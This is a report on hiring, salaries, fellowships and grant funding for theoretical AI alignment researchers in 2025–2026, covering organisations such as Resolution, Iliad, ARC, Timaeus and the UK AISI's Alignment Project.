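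The last item could become large. The founders said at the launch that most of the expected benefit comes from automation succeeding, "which means lots of tokens" (the units in which companies charge for the use of language models). If automated research goes well, they want to raise at least ten times as much money. The number of theorists would not necessarily rise with the budget, because the money could go to machines that do part of their work. Demand for theorists could also increase, if each good one becomes more valuable once AI systems can carry out the routine steps.

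The condition attached to the $52 million suggests that Coefficient Giving sees hiring as a real uncertainty. Resolution's founders say the shortage of experienced researchers who could help start new teams is one of the obstacles to spending money in the field, and they admit that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people.

### Iliad

Iliad began as a series of conferences and became an organisation in May 2025. Gietelink Oldenziel announced the first conference, on theoretical alignment, in June 2024, the month MIRI's team broke up, and a second in April 2025. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $200,000 for the second. According to Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's advice, the money went to Epistea, a Czech nonprofit.

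By August 2026 Iliad had roughly 15 to 20 full-time staff across operations and research. Much of its work is teaching, so not all of them should be counted as theorists. Its main programme, the Iliad Intensive, is a four-week course on mostly theoretical approaches to alignment. Some participants go on to a three-month research fellowship with a mentor. Iliad also organises conferences, helps to start research organisations and an academic journal, and has its own research team.

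As Iliad grew, most of the jobs it advertised in June and August 2026 did not involve theoretical research, though a theorist could do several of them. Six of the seven roles advertised in June were to run operations, direct the fellowship, coordinate research groups and write grant applications, build software, lead the technical side, and recruit mathematicians and scientists. Only the seventh included original alignment research, along with writing course material and mentoring fellows. In August Iliad was looking for more staff for its education team, including a teaching lead, a curriculum lead and someone to look after participants' wellbeing.

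The course has grown much faster than the staff. About 16 people took part in April, 15 in June and 37 in August, and the number of applicants per cohort rose tenfold between April and September. Iliad planned three more cohorts for September, October and November. If each were as large as the August one, about 180 people would have taken the course in 2026, several times the number paid to do theoretical alignment research in late 2025. Gietelink Oldenziel also announced three more fellowship cohorts to begin before the end of the year.

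Iliad hopes to run cohorts in London and the San Francisco Bay Area every month in 2027, if funding and applications allow. Two cohorts of 37 people each month would come to almost 900 people a year. Many of them would presumably return to their degrees or take other jobs in AI safety, and some would find that the work doesn't suit them. But unless the number of research posts also grows, a larger course would mostly mean more trained people competing for each one.

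Iliad's director of education wrote that priorities, role descriptions and reporting lines there "tend to be in rapid flux", and that hardly any module of the first course existed more than two days before someone had to teach it. Because the organisation is so young, it may grow or shrink considerably within a year.

### New posts and moved posts

A new employer can announce dozens of jobs but add few to the field. All seven of Resolution's named founders came from UK AISI or Timaeus. If those organisations don't replace them, Resolution's headcount rises by seven but the field's total stays the same.

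Suppose, as an invented example, that half of Resolution's staff do theory, and that 12 of these theorists came from Timaeus and UK AISI, where their old posts disappear. With 40 staff, Resolution would have 20 theorists, but the field would gain only 8 posts. With 80 staff, it would have 40 theorists, and the field would gain 28 posts. Compared with the rough figure of 40 people for late 2025, these are gains of 20 and 70 percent. The people who moved were hired first, so the field's net gain depends almost entirely on whom Resolution hires from now on.

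If Resolution recruits from ARC or Simplex, the total again stays the same unless those groups replace the people who leave. Resolution expected both groups to grow, which makes replacement more likely. If it recruits a mathematician from a university, alignment gains a theorist, as happened when Murfet left a tenured post for Timaeus. If UK AISI replaces the researchers who left, the posts at Resolution add to the total after all.

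Almost all of Iliad's posts are new, since the organisation did not exist before May 2025, but the share that are in research is unknown. ARC had added at most one or two researchers by September 2026. Overall growth by then was therefore modest, and most of the announced expansion had not yet happened.

The promised research posts are also mainly for people with experience. A senior theorist may have several employers to choose from in late 2026, but Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers so early in their careers that they need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may harm that group's prospects, and they have asked for ideas on how the field could create something like postdoctoral positions for younger people with their own research plans. Iliad is training people who could fill such positions, but few exist yet, so newcomers who do well on its course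 have a choice of further fellowships instead.

### Which kinds of theory are growing

Most of the new money is for theory that connects to how companies now train AI systems. Resolution lists scalable oversight among its interests, meaning methods, such as debate, for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. It also lists learning theory, including Timaeus's speciality, and heuristic arguments, the kind of mathematical explanation that ARC is looking for. Another area is "personas", the study of simple patterns in how models behave.

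The founders hope to prove asymptotic guarantees, as UK AISI's team was already trying to do. They plan to prove them under assumptions about the training process, since they do not expect to prove them for neural networks themselves. They would then run experiments and adjust real training methods to meet those assumptions as closely as possible. Someone who enjoys pure mathematics could have a job in such a programme but would need to work closely with engineers.

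Resolution's list of research areas also includes agent foundations, under game theory, alongside the design of rules for interacting agents. This does not guarantee jobs in the field, because Resolution intended to begin with research divisions for only some of its areas, and the choice depends on which directors join. A strong director from agent foundations could presumably get the subject included. The founders describe its goals as distant but expect that some of its deep ideas could be useful sooner, in combination with existing language models. Resolution might therefore suit a researcher who wants to apply a result about tiling to a training method better than one who wants to study tiling for its own sake.

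Iliad has done more to include agent foundations, at least in its teaching and events. Iliad's *Announcement* of its course listed agent foundations as a topic, along with learning theory and interpretability, and the course materials include a group of modules on agency. Gietelink Oldenziel announced agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026. A conference gives researchers an audience and perhaps a collaborator, and a course gives them students, but neither provides a year-round salary.

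Among the existing agent foundations groups, CORAL is in a relatively good position. According to ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that works mostly on AI policy, Vanessa Kosoy's work with CORAL is funded until about the end of 2027, partly by UK AISI and ARIA. Many independent researchers, including Demski, have funding for less time, and CORAL's grants show that even very abstract work can get government money. But the funding keeps only a small group going for another year or so. McAleese counted CORAL as 2 FTE, and MIRI's former team had five times as many people.

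## What job advertisements show about hiring

Job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a theorist's prospects depend heavily on how much research they have already done. Experienced researchers could find full-time posts with no stated end date, at salaries from about $80,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. People without a track record of papers, theorems, widely read posts or other work that an employer could judge from outside mostly found places lasting a few weeks or months. Whether they could stay often depended on grants that the employer had not yet received.

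Only eight employers placed these advertisements, so the sample is small. Four are ARC, Timaeus, Resolution and Iliad. A fifth, Principia, is a new London research programme under Andrew Saxe that builds simple mathematical models of how neural networks learn. Dovetail, Altair's agent foundations group, offered a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term research or training place. ACS Research studies the psychology of language models and how AI could gradually take power away from people. Principles of Intelligence, which also runs a fellowship called PIBBSS, placed a *Research Scientists* advertisement for a post applying statistical physics to interpretability.

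### Pay and length of contract

The yearly figures for hourly posts in this table assume 40 paid hours a week for 52 weeks.

| Employer and date | Length | Yearly pay | Place | Background asked for | What continuation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 2025, visiting researcher | 1–3 months | $150,000–400,000 for most staff | Berkeley | Strong maths, physics or computer science | Fit with the team |
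| Timaeus, January 2026, research scientist | 6–12 months | $104,000–208,000 ($50–100 an hour) | Remote | Graduate degree, strong maths, research experience | New grants |
| ACS Research, online in February 2026 | 1–2 years | $80,000–300,000 | Prague, London or Bay Area | Varies by role | Not stated |
| Principia, February 2026, research fellow | 6 months | $80,000–100,000 ($40,000–50,000 for the term) | London | Research experience, strong theory | Mutual interest and funding |
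| Timaeus, spring 2026, theorist | Not stated | $80,000–200,000 | Remote, with three hubs | Graduate degree in maths or similar, preferably a PhD | Not stated |
| Dovetail, May 2026, fellow | 10 weeks | £62,400 (£30 an hour) | Remote, UK residents only | Graduate-level maths, with or without a degree | Funding |
| Principles of Intelligence, for July 2026, research scientist | Permanent | $100,000–250,000 | Remote | PhD or equivalent experience | Not stated |
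| Iliad, August 2026, education staff | Full-time, contract and trial posts | Not stated | Not stated | Varies by role | Not stated |
| Resolution, September 2026, philosopher | Not stated | $236,000–930,000 | Berkeley | PhD or a record of rigorous research | Not stated |

The hourly rates look more generous than they are. Timaeus started from a salary band of $80,000 to $160,000 and added about 30 percent because contractors get no health insurance or paid leave. A contractor who took five weeks off in a year would earn $94,000 to $188,000 and still have to buy insurance. Timaeus also didn't promise a full year of work, since grants of 6 to 12 months paid for it. It was interested in keeping successful contractors for longer but couldn't commit without more funding.

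Dovetail's annual rate of £62,400 is about $81,000 at $1.30 to the pound, close to the bottom of Timaeus's pay band. But Dovetail's fellows work for only ten weeks, so they earn £12,000 full-time or £6,000 half-time. Dovetail wanted roughly four to six people, and Principia wanted two or three fellows for six months each. These six to nine positions add up to only about two or three years of full-time work.

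Timaeus's terms improved in the spring. The top of its pay range rose from $160,000 to $200,000, though the whole increase came from a 25 percent bonus for working at one of its hubs. More importantly, Timaeus offered ordinary employment as an alternative to a contract. By then it had about 20 people, far more than the 8 full-time equivalents that McAleese had estimated in September 2025. A new recruit still could not count on much stability, because Timaeus planned to make its first offers by late May, for researchers who would report to Daniel Murfet or to a project's leader, and in June Murfet helped launch Resolution.

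In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer but won't match the equity at AI companies. Researchers who can reliably take a well-defined project from start to finish typically join at $236,000 or $346,000, and someone who can lead a larger and vaguer area would probably get $451,000. The two highest levels, $670,000 and $930,000, are for exceptional candidates. OpenAI advertised $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity for an alignment researcher.

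These salaries are for people who work in Berkeley. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing, for another job at Resolution, also gives rates for remote staff, which are about 60 percent of the in-person rates at every level except the highest. If the same reduction applies to researchers, a theorist at the lowest level would earn $141,000 working remotely, which is within Timaeus's range.

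Resolution's positions have no stated end date, but the $108 million base of its grant would pay 60 people for only about five years, even if it spent nothing on computing or benefits. At an average of $346,000, their salaries would cost about $21 million a year.

### Who can take these posts

Some of the shortest posts exclude applicants who would need a visa. ARIA, the British research agency, funded Dovetail's fellowship on conditions that limited it to people already living in the UK and entitled to work there. Principia could not sponsor visas in its February round. The better-paying employers are more flexible. Resolution sponsors visas for jobs in Berkeley, Timaeus for London and sometimes Berkeley, and Principles of Intelligence for either city, depending on the candidate. ARC can also sponsor visas and is exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the usual American visa for skilled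 workers. A newcomer from India or Brazil may therefore find it easier to work legally in a permanent post than in the fellowship that would prepare them for it.

Few of the advertised posts suit someone who only wants to prove theorems. Dovetail's research is purely mathematical, and ARC treats machine learning experience as a bonus. But the research scientists in Timaeus's January advertisement were to run experiments, and only one of the three profiles Timaeus described in the spring was for a theorist. One post at ACS Research has "agent foundations" in its title, but whoever gets it will turn ideas about AI psychology into machine learning experiments. Resolution expects some of its philosophers' projects to be primarily conceptual and others to involve work with empirical researchers.

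Resolution's general research post is broader. The *Research Scientist* listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, still online in November 2026, includes learning theory, complexity theory and experimental design among its subjects. The post was open to people in Berkeley or London and to remote workers.

### From a first course to a permanent post

Newcomers usually start with a course or fellowship, then do a trial or visiting period, then work on a contract, and sometimes get a permanent post. No employer requires all of these steps, and a researcher with a strong record can skip most of them. Someone without such a record may repeat a step several times.

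One way to start in the field is the Iliad Intensive, a four-week course whose cohorts grew from about 16 people in April 2026 to 37 in August. Iliad did not say how many people applied, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate, but the number of applicants rose tenfold by September. If the September cohort was as large as August's, each place had roughly four times as many applicants as in April. Iliad said it could raise its admission standards while taking more people.

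Four weeks of lessons give an employer little to judge. The next step is the three-month Iliad Fellowship, in which participants do their own research. Principles of Intelligence's *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* announcement describes three months as enough time to produce substantial research. The early fellows had less guidance than this suggests, because Iliad only worked out what it wanted them to produce late in the summer programme. Iliad also has its fellows teach on the Intensive because it is short of teachers. After the fellowship, some can get an extension or join a new research project that Iliad supports.

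The MATS training programme has a separate stream for each mentor or organisation. Its *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page describes a stream in which fellows work at ARC's office in Berkeley and meet a mentor at least once a week, usually for an hour but sometimes for two or three. Most of the projects are theoretical, such as finding a method to estimate a network's average output from its parameters, or finding cases where a proposed method fails. Fellows should be as good at mathematics as a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, communicate well and take an interest in ARC's broader research plans, but they don't need publications.

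Dovetail set a similar standard and accepted anyone from talented undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Its selection process tests whether people can find a problem as well as solve one. After two interviews, applicants spend six to ten hours writing a research proposal, for which Dovetail pays £200. The fellowship lasts ten weeks. Dovetail estimates that people need about six of them to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas relate to its problems, which leaves four to carry out the proposal. It says big results usually take longer, and asks fellows to write up whatever they have done.

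At the trial stage, the employer can watch the person work, and ARC's visiting posts are the clearest example. In 2025 its selection of theorists began with a three-hour test of puzzles in mathematics and computer science, followed by a short phone call and a day of interviews at the office. Applicants did not need alignment experience. ARC expected to invite a third to a half of its visitors to join full time. The MATS stream can also lead to a full-time job, since ARC wants fellows who might be interested in one by September 2027.

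The share of visitors ARC expected to stay was a forecast, and the size of its team is a reason to treat it with caution. ARC had four permanent team members when it published the 2025 advertisement, and apart from Christiano's return, the team had not grown by September 2026. Either ARC had few visitors, or fewer stayed than it expected, or departures offset arrivals. ARC had also stopped hiring in April 2025, planning to resume around August, so nobody could take this route for several months.

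Principles of Intelligence offered another kind of trial in March 2026. It hired people on temporary contracts to help finish papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and promised to consider the best of these hires for permanent jobs. Even if no job follows, a published paper gives the researcher evidence to show other employers. A visitor who spends ten weeks finding out that an approach to a theoretical problem doesn't work has less to show them, unless someone at the host organisation will explain why the work was good.

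Employers offering contracts of six months or more usually ask for evidence of past research. Principia preferred candidates with formal degrees but cared most about publications, preprints, technical reports or substantial independent projects. It also asked applicants to give a short talk on their research and name two or three referees. Timaeus asked for research experience and a graduate degree or equivalent, and set a paid four-hour assessment.

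For permanent posts, employers want to know whether a person can work without close supervision. ARC will consider people for a permanent job without a visit first. In 2025 it expected to do so only for those with a legible research record, and in November 2026 it still described the requirements as significantly higher. Principles of Intelligence asked candidates to present their past work and do a one-day paid trial. Resolution wants philosophers who can identify important questions in areas where even the concepts are unclear, and tests them with a timed, paid exercise. In the spring, Timaeus was looking for people who could supervise AI research assistants. It compared this to supervising graduate students, which few people have done at the start of a career.

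Someone who did the Iliad Intensive, a three-month fellowship, a ten-week visit and a six-month contract would spend about a year in temporary positions, not counting the gaps between them. Each requires a separate application and possibly a move between London and Berkeley. A doctorate also takes years and often leads to short contracts, but doctoral students normally know at the start who will pay them for the next few years.

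### Acceptance and placement rates

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, a rate of 5.5 percent. It used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. About 600 people reached the final stage, where mentors ranked those who had applied to their streams. Applicants could choose several tracks, including theory, so the rate for theorists may be quite different. The scoring formula for the empirical track gave mathematics a weight of only 7 percent, so a pure mathematician had good reason to choose theory.

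Other programmes can be harder to get into. Zurek (2026) reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, citing her own then unpublished research, that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. She also expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such fellowships in 2026. Both figures can be true if people apply to many programmes. Someone rejected by five programmes and accepted by a sixth adds five rejections to the statistics but still gets a place, so low acceptance rates exaggerate how many people never get one.

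Most of these fellows don't do theory. But if even 2 percent (an invented figure) wanted a theoretical position, that would be 40 to 50 people in one year, about as many as held such positions in late 2025.

According to Zurek, many fellowships take fewer fellows than they have room for, so a shortage of places does not explain every rejection. Either they can't find enough good applicants, or they fail to recognise them. She leans towards the second explanation, because programmes with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

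Placement rates look much better than acceptance rates. Zurek cites a MATS figure that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. She doubts that fellowships as a whole do better, and thinks they may do worse. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, at least half of the respondents in most cohorts said they worked at an AI safety organisation, but only 123 people responded, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. Neither figure measures how many found work in theory, because a mathematician who finishes a fellowship and takes a job testing language models counts as a success in both.

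Survey respondents also reported how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV had 30, professional contacts 24 and a mentor's reference 21. People could learn mathematics elsewhere, but they would find it harder to get a recommendation from someone an alignment employer trusts.

### What employers say they lack

Employers mostly say they lack senior people. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers trying to enter the field and too few experienced ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations with money to spend may still refuse to hire juniors. They look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately.

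MATS trains junior researchers, so it had little reason to exaggerate a finding that employers mostly want senior ones. It had more reason to exaggerate its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring. Teichman presents the report as a synthesis of impressions and does not count how many people held each view. Zurek reaches similar conclusions about senior researchers, but she relies heavily on his report, so her agreement is weak independent confirmation. She adds that research managers are especially hard to find and that a good one need not be a great researcher.

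The shortage of supervisors helps explain why the advertisements look as they do. Resolution pays up to $930,000 but has no current plans to hire people who need substantial mentoring. The ARC stream at MATS lists five mentors, including every full-time researcher that ARC had in September 2026. Even with more money for junior salaries, ARC could take only ten fellows at a time if each mentor supervised two, and its own research would probably slow down.

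Theorists can struggle to find jobs even when employers have vacancies they cannot fill. Newcomers who can prove theorems but need help choosing which ones to work on compete for a few temporary places, while an employer looking for someone to lead a research programme may find nobody suitable. High salaries might attract university mathematicians, who know how to supervise research but may not know which problems matter for alignment.

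MATS's previous report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, from May 2024, drew on 31 interviews and divided researchers into types. It found strong demand for "Iterators", who run experiments within an established research programme, and less for "Connectors", who create new programmes. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff also wanted "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate. In late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators for technical research, but most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over day-to-day experiments.

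This is only a forecast, but if it is correct, it would favor theorists who can open up a new area over those who hoped to start with routine work on someone else's problem. A reader of the report asked how accurate the 2024 edition had been and worried that jobs for Connectors might never appear. Teichman replied that he hadn't formally assessed the earlier predictions but thought the types still made sense.

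### Jobs that nobody advertises

The same interviews show why advertisements give an incomplete picture of hiring. Employers told MATS that they valued having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, above job interviews, credentials and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. An employer who already knows a suitable person may have no reason to advertise.

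Some jobs are filled without being advertised to outsiders. Resolution's first staff, for example, moved over from Timaeus and UK AISI before it opened its first hiring round, and none of their jobs appeared in an advertisement that an outsider could answer. This probably matters more in theoretical research than in empirical research, where a stranger can at least show working code or experimental results. An expert needs some time to judge an unfinished definition, and few employers will spend that time on every applicant.

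Even fellowships may be too short to solve this problem. Some employers told MATS that three months was often not enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. A trial that short should work reasonably well for a programmer, but in agent foundations it would end before the research began, since Dovetail's fellows need about six weeks to learn the background.

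An advertisement does not always mean a vacancy. ARC left its application form open during its 2025 hiring pause and planned to process the applications once hiring resumed. In November 2026 it was accepting expressions of interest from engineers who could automate its research, but had no definite plan to hire any. Only MATS, among these employers, published its number of applicants, so we can't tell whether ARC chooses its visitors from a dozen plausible candidates or several hundred.

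## What grant records show about funding outside a job

A theorist who cannot get an advertised post can apply for a grant or ask for donations. Public money for alignment research grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, but much of it went to people who already had an employer. The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by UK AISI, put about £27 million into 60 projects in its first round. Of eleven awards that AISI and the recipients' institutions have described, nine went to university academics, and none clearly went to someone without a job.

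### How a grant differs from a salary

An employer pays its staff every month, deals with tax and usually contributes to a pension or, in the United States, health insurance. Researchers on grants have to arrange these things themselves. They write a proposal and a budget, then either receive the money personally or find a charity or university to hold it for them. When the grant ends, their income stops, and nobody owes them notice or redundancy pay.

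Philanthropic funders differ in whether they pay individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individual researchers as well as to organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives mainly to charities, so an independent researcher normally needs a fiscal sponsor to receive its money. Manifund is a charity that runs a website where people post proposals and donors choose which to fund. It can receive donations for a researcher's project and pass them on.

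A grant is worth less than a salary of the same size. Judging by the 30 percent that Timaeus added to its contractors' pay, a one-year grant of $100,000 is worth about as much as a $77,000 salary. If the researcher then has no income for three months before the next grant, the money has to last 15 months, and the equivalent salary falls to about $62,000 a year.

Grants also don't usually come with a visa or colleagues. A researcher can often accept one without leaving home, which helps people whom an employer could not sponsor, but it doesn't give them the right to move to Berkeley or London, where most of the possible collaborators are. Working alone is a particular problem in theoretical work, because an unfinished definition produces no experimental results that could show it is wrong.

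### Abram Demski after MIRI

Replacing a salary can take a lot of time, even for an established researcher like Abram Demski. Discussions about the future of MIRI's agent foundations team took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and he later spent time applying for grants and looking for jobs. A little over a month after losing his post, he still had no funding and decided to mostly stop worrying about it and return to research.

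He chose to continue with the same subject and made tiling his main programme, after several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that this seemed better than changing direction. He also wanted to work more openly, partly because secret research at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out and partly because he thought secrecy slowed research by cutting it off from feedback. He began opening some of his research video calls to the public. This let possible donors see what they would be funding, and it could replace some of the conversation he had lost with his colleagues.

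Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of taking money directly from people who valued his work instead of regularly justifying it in grant applications. One early supporter chose the $50 tier partly because it was the highest. After Demski added a $500 tier, someone promptly took it, and readers urged him to add tiers of $1,000 and $5,000.

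Even so, Demski would have needed many supporters to make a living. Timaeus's lowest contractor rate in January 2026 was equivalent to $104,000 for a full year. To match that before fees, he would have needed 18 people paying $500 a month, 174 paying $50 or 867 paying $10. Few theorists have that many admirers who can afford to give, and those who do have usually built a readership while someone else was paying them.

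Patreon also has a tax disadvantage for American donors, so one reader suggested that Demski add a page on Manifund. A $1,000 gift through a charity costs $650 for a donor who can deduct it and pays a marginal tax rate of 35 percent, while the same gift on Patreon costs the full $1,000.

Demski eventually found grants and donations, and his later post at AFFINE may have given him more security, though a job title alone does not guarantee a long-term salary. His case is encouraging in that he kept working on one of the most abstract problems in the field. But he had spent years at the best-known employer of agent foundations researchers, and a newcomer with the same ideas would probably have struggled much more to raise the money.

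### Applications and awards in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the best-documented source of recent grants for theory. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. New partners had added £12 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth of the project's total funding.

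The programme was open to theory from the start. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which introduced the call, explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. One was learning theory. AISI invited researchers to map how training can lead the same network to different solutions, and suggested tracking quantities such as the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory.

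AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 percent. Only about one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, but 59 percent of those who did got a grant. Each shortlisted team worked with a research sponsor, a member of AISI's network, to improve its plan and budget before a separate panel judged them.

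The awards went to far fewer countries than the applications came from. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the 60 projects came from eight countries. At least 34 countries therefore had applicants but no one leading a funded project. This could reflect the quality of the proposals, the funders' preferences or the small number of applications from many countries.

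If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the mean grant was £450,000. The programme's range was £50,000 to £1 million, so the mean is a poor guide to what any one team received. The total may also include the value of computing credits, in which case the mean cash grant was smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each of four Canadian projects would get $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second. If these are Canadian dollars, each project would get about £89,000 a year at C$1.85 to the pound, a fifth of the £450,000 mean.

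Although quick for a government programme, the process was slow for someone with no income. The call opened on 30 July 2025, and AISI planned to announce its decisions by 19 November. Successful applicants would then have two weeks to sign an agreement and about two more to start work. Because AISI normally pays a month in arrears, a researcher on this schedule would have first been paid around mid-January 2026, five and a half months after the call opened. AISI did not name the winners publicly until February, so some may have waited longer.

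### How much of the money went to theory, and to whom

AISI, CIFAR (a Canadian research institute) and three of the recipients' institutions have described eleven of the awards. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes one, and the ELLIS Institute, a German centre for AI research, describes its own. The last column of the table is a judgment based on these short descriptions.

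| Project leaders | Subject | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Mostly theory |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system | Mostly theory |
| John Duchi (Stanford) | The data that agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Mostly theory |
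| Alex Smolin (Toulouse) and Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Misalignment and trust between people and AI systems | Mostly theory |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Provable guarantees for groups of AI agents | Mostly theory |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Whether corrective training can be a trustworthy safety mechanism | Mostly theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | A training method with more predictable outcomes | Mixed |
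| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning | Mixed |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Failure rates too small for ordinary testing to measure | Mixed |
| LawZero (nonprofit) | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Mostly empirical |
| Three group leaders (ELLIS Institute) | Models' ability to detect that they are being tested | Mostly empirical |

Six of the eleven look mostly theoretical. If the other 49 projects split the same way, about 33 of the 60 would be mostly theoretical, but the eleven are not a random sample. AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the programme, and the rest come from institutions that wanted to publicise their success. A loose guess is that 15 to 35 of the 60 are mostly theoretical.

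These projects also count as alignment theory only under a broad definition. Bergemann and Morris, for example, are economists who design rules and incentives for people and are now applying those tools to AI. None of the eleven projects is clearly agent foundations research, though Van Roy's mathematical model of misalignment comes closest. The programme may therefore have supported theory in general a great deal but done little for the people who lost their jobs at MIRI.

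University academics lead nine of the eleven projects. If the same share held across the whole programme, they would lead about 49 of the 60. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because universities have press offices that announce grants, while an independent researcher may only mention one on a personal website. The programme's rules still make it likely that a large majority of leaders are employed.

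A grant to a professor can still create jobs for other people. AISI lets recipients spend the money on postdoctoral researchers and on PhD students who work on the project, but not on a full four-year doctorate. The ELLIS grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years.

Suppose, as three invented assumptions, that a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, that all of the £27 million goes on staff, and that a quarter of the work is theoretical. The programme would then pay for about 68 years of theoretical work, enough for 34 people over two years. That is close to the roughly 40 people who did alignment theory in late 2025. Some of the money would pay for the time of professors who already had salaries, but the rest could fund many temporary posts. Universities would list these posts under economics or statistics, so someone looking for work in theory might not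 recognise them as alignment jobs.

### What the terms mean for someone without an employer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) required lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the funding period, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). PhD students could lead a project only if their university employed them. At a webinar for applicants, AISI still encouraged independent researchers to apply and said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant.

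AISI did not explain how an independent researcher with a host would satisfy the employment rule. The host might give the researcher a fixed-term contract, or AISI might make an exception. Joining someone else's project is simpler, because collaborators do not need to belong to the host and can work as individual consultants. But the host then controls the money and decides how to pay collaborators, who depend on the lead applicant for both work and income.

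AISI pays in arrears, which is another reason to have a host. The researcher works for a month, reports on agreed milestones and then gets paid. A university can cover salaries from its own funds while it waits. A researcher without a host who lives on £4,000 a month would need at least that much in savings to begin, and more if AISI questioned a report. AISI could make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

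The grants are also tied to the organisation that holds them. If a professor moves to another university, the funding agreement ends, and the postdoctoral researchers on the project could lose their pay. If the team cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying and ask for part of the money back unless there is a good reason.

AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects and only 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. For comparison, Altair hoped to have material for one paper after three years of work in agent foundations. A theorist could divide a long programme into shorter pieces, but would have to describe the result of each piece before starting it.

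The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to meet every selection criterion, including "clear, tangible outputs", a realistic timetable, work that goes beyond incremental improvements, and a team with the expertise and track record to deliver. AISI had no preference between theoretical and empirical work and accepted research papers as outputs, so a new theorem could qualify, but a proposal to spend a year looking for the right definition would have been much harder to defend.

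Track record mattered from the first application form, which asked for up to five previous research outputs from the applicant and any collaborators, along with a description of the problem in no more than 500 words. AISI told people who wanted to change careers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. It had no preference for large teams over single researchers.

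The programme offered some of the support that a lone researcher lacks. Recipients could typically expect monthly calls with their research sponsor, and the budget could include a share of office rent and administrative costs. But the budget could not cover training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. A mathematician who needed six months to learn the alignment literature would have had to find other funding for that time.

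### The round that did not open

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the British government both promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* for the summer. By August the programme's website carried a notice that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

The notice gave no reason. The departures to Resolution in June would have made it harder to support a new group of grantees, but a change in budget or priorities could explain the decision just as well.

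AISI had invited unsuccessful teams to revise their proposals for future rounds, and some had presumably done so, but they had nowhere to submit the new versions, at least in 2026. People already working on grants also lost a possible source of renewal. A 12-month project that began in February 2026 would end in February 2027, perhaps before another suitable call opened. The promise of further academic grants gives university researchers some hope, but less to theorists who have no university to apply through.

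### Coefficient Giving, ARIA and smaller public grants

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Coefficient Giving, its main funder, paid for around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, or three times as much. Neither figure separates theory from empirical work.

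Coefficient Giving's later grant of $160 million to Resolution is about 13 times its 2024 total. Theorists who benefit from that money will mostly do so through a job at Resolution or a grant from it. This may be simpler than raising money on their own, but it gives one organisation a great deal of influence over who can continue their work.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on guaranteed-safe AI, has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. ARIA also funded Dovetail's short fellowship, so at least a little of its money has gone to agent foundations.

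A newer ARIA programme deals with trust among AI agents that negotiate and work together. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, with a deadline in March 2026. One track was for fundamental research that turns practical security methods into provable guarantees, and ARIA planned to fund three research centres and 4 to 12 smaller teams on it. A theorist who works on cooperation between agents could fit this track, but someone studying how an agent can trust its own successor would have to show how the result applies to systems being built now.

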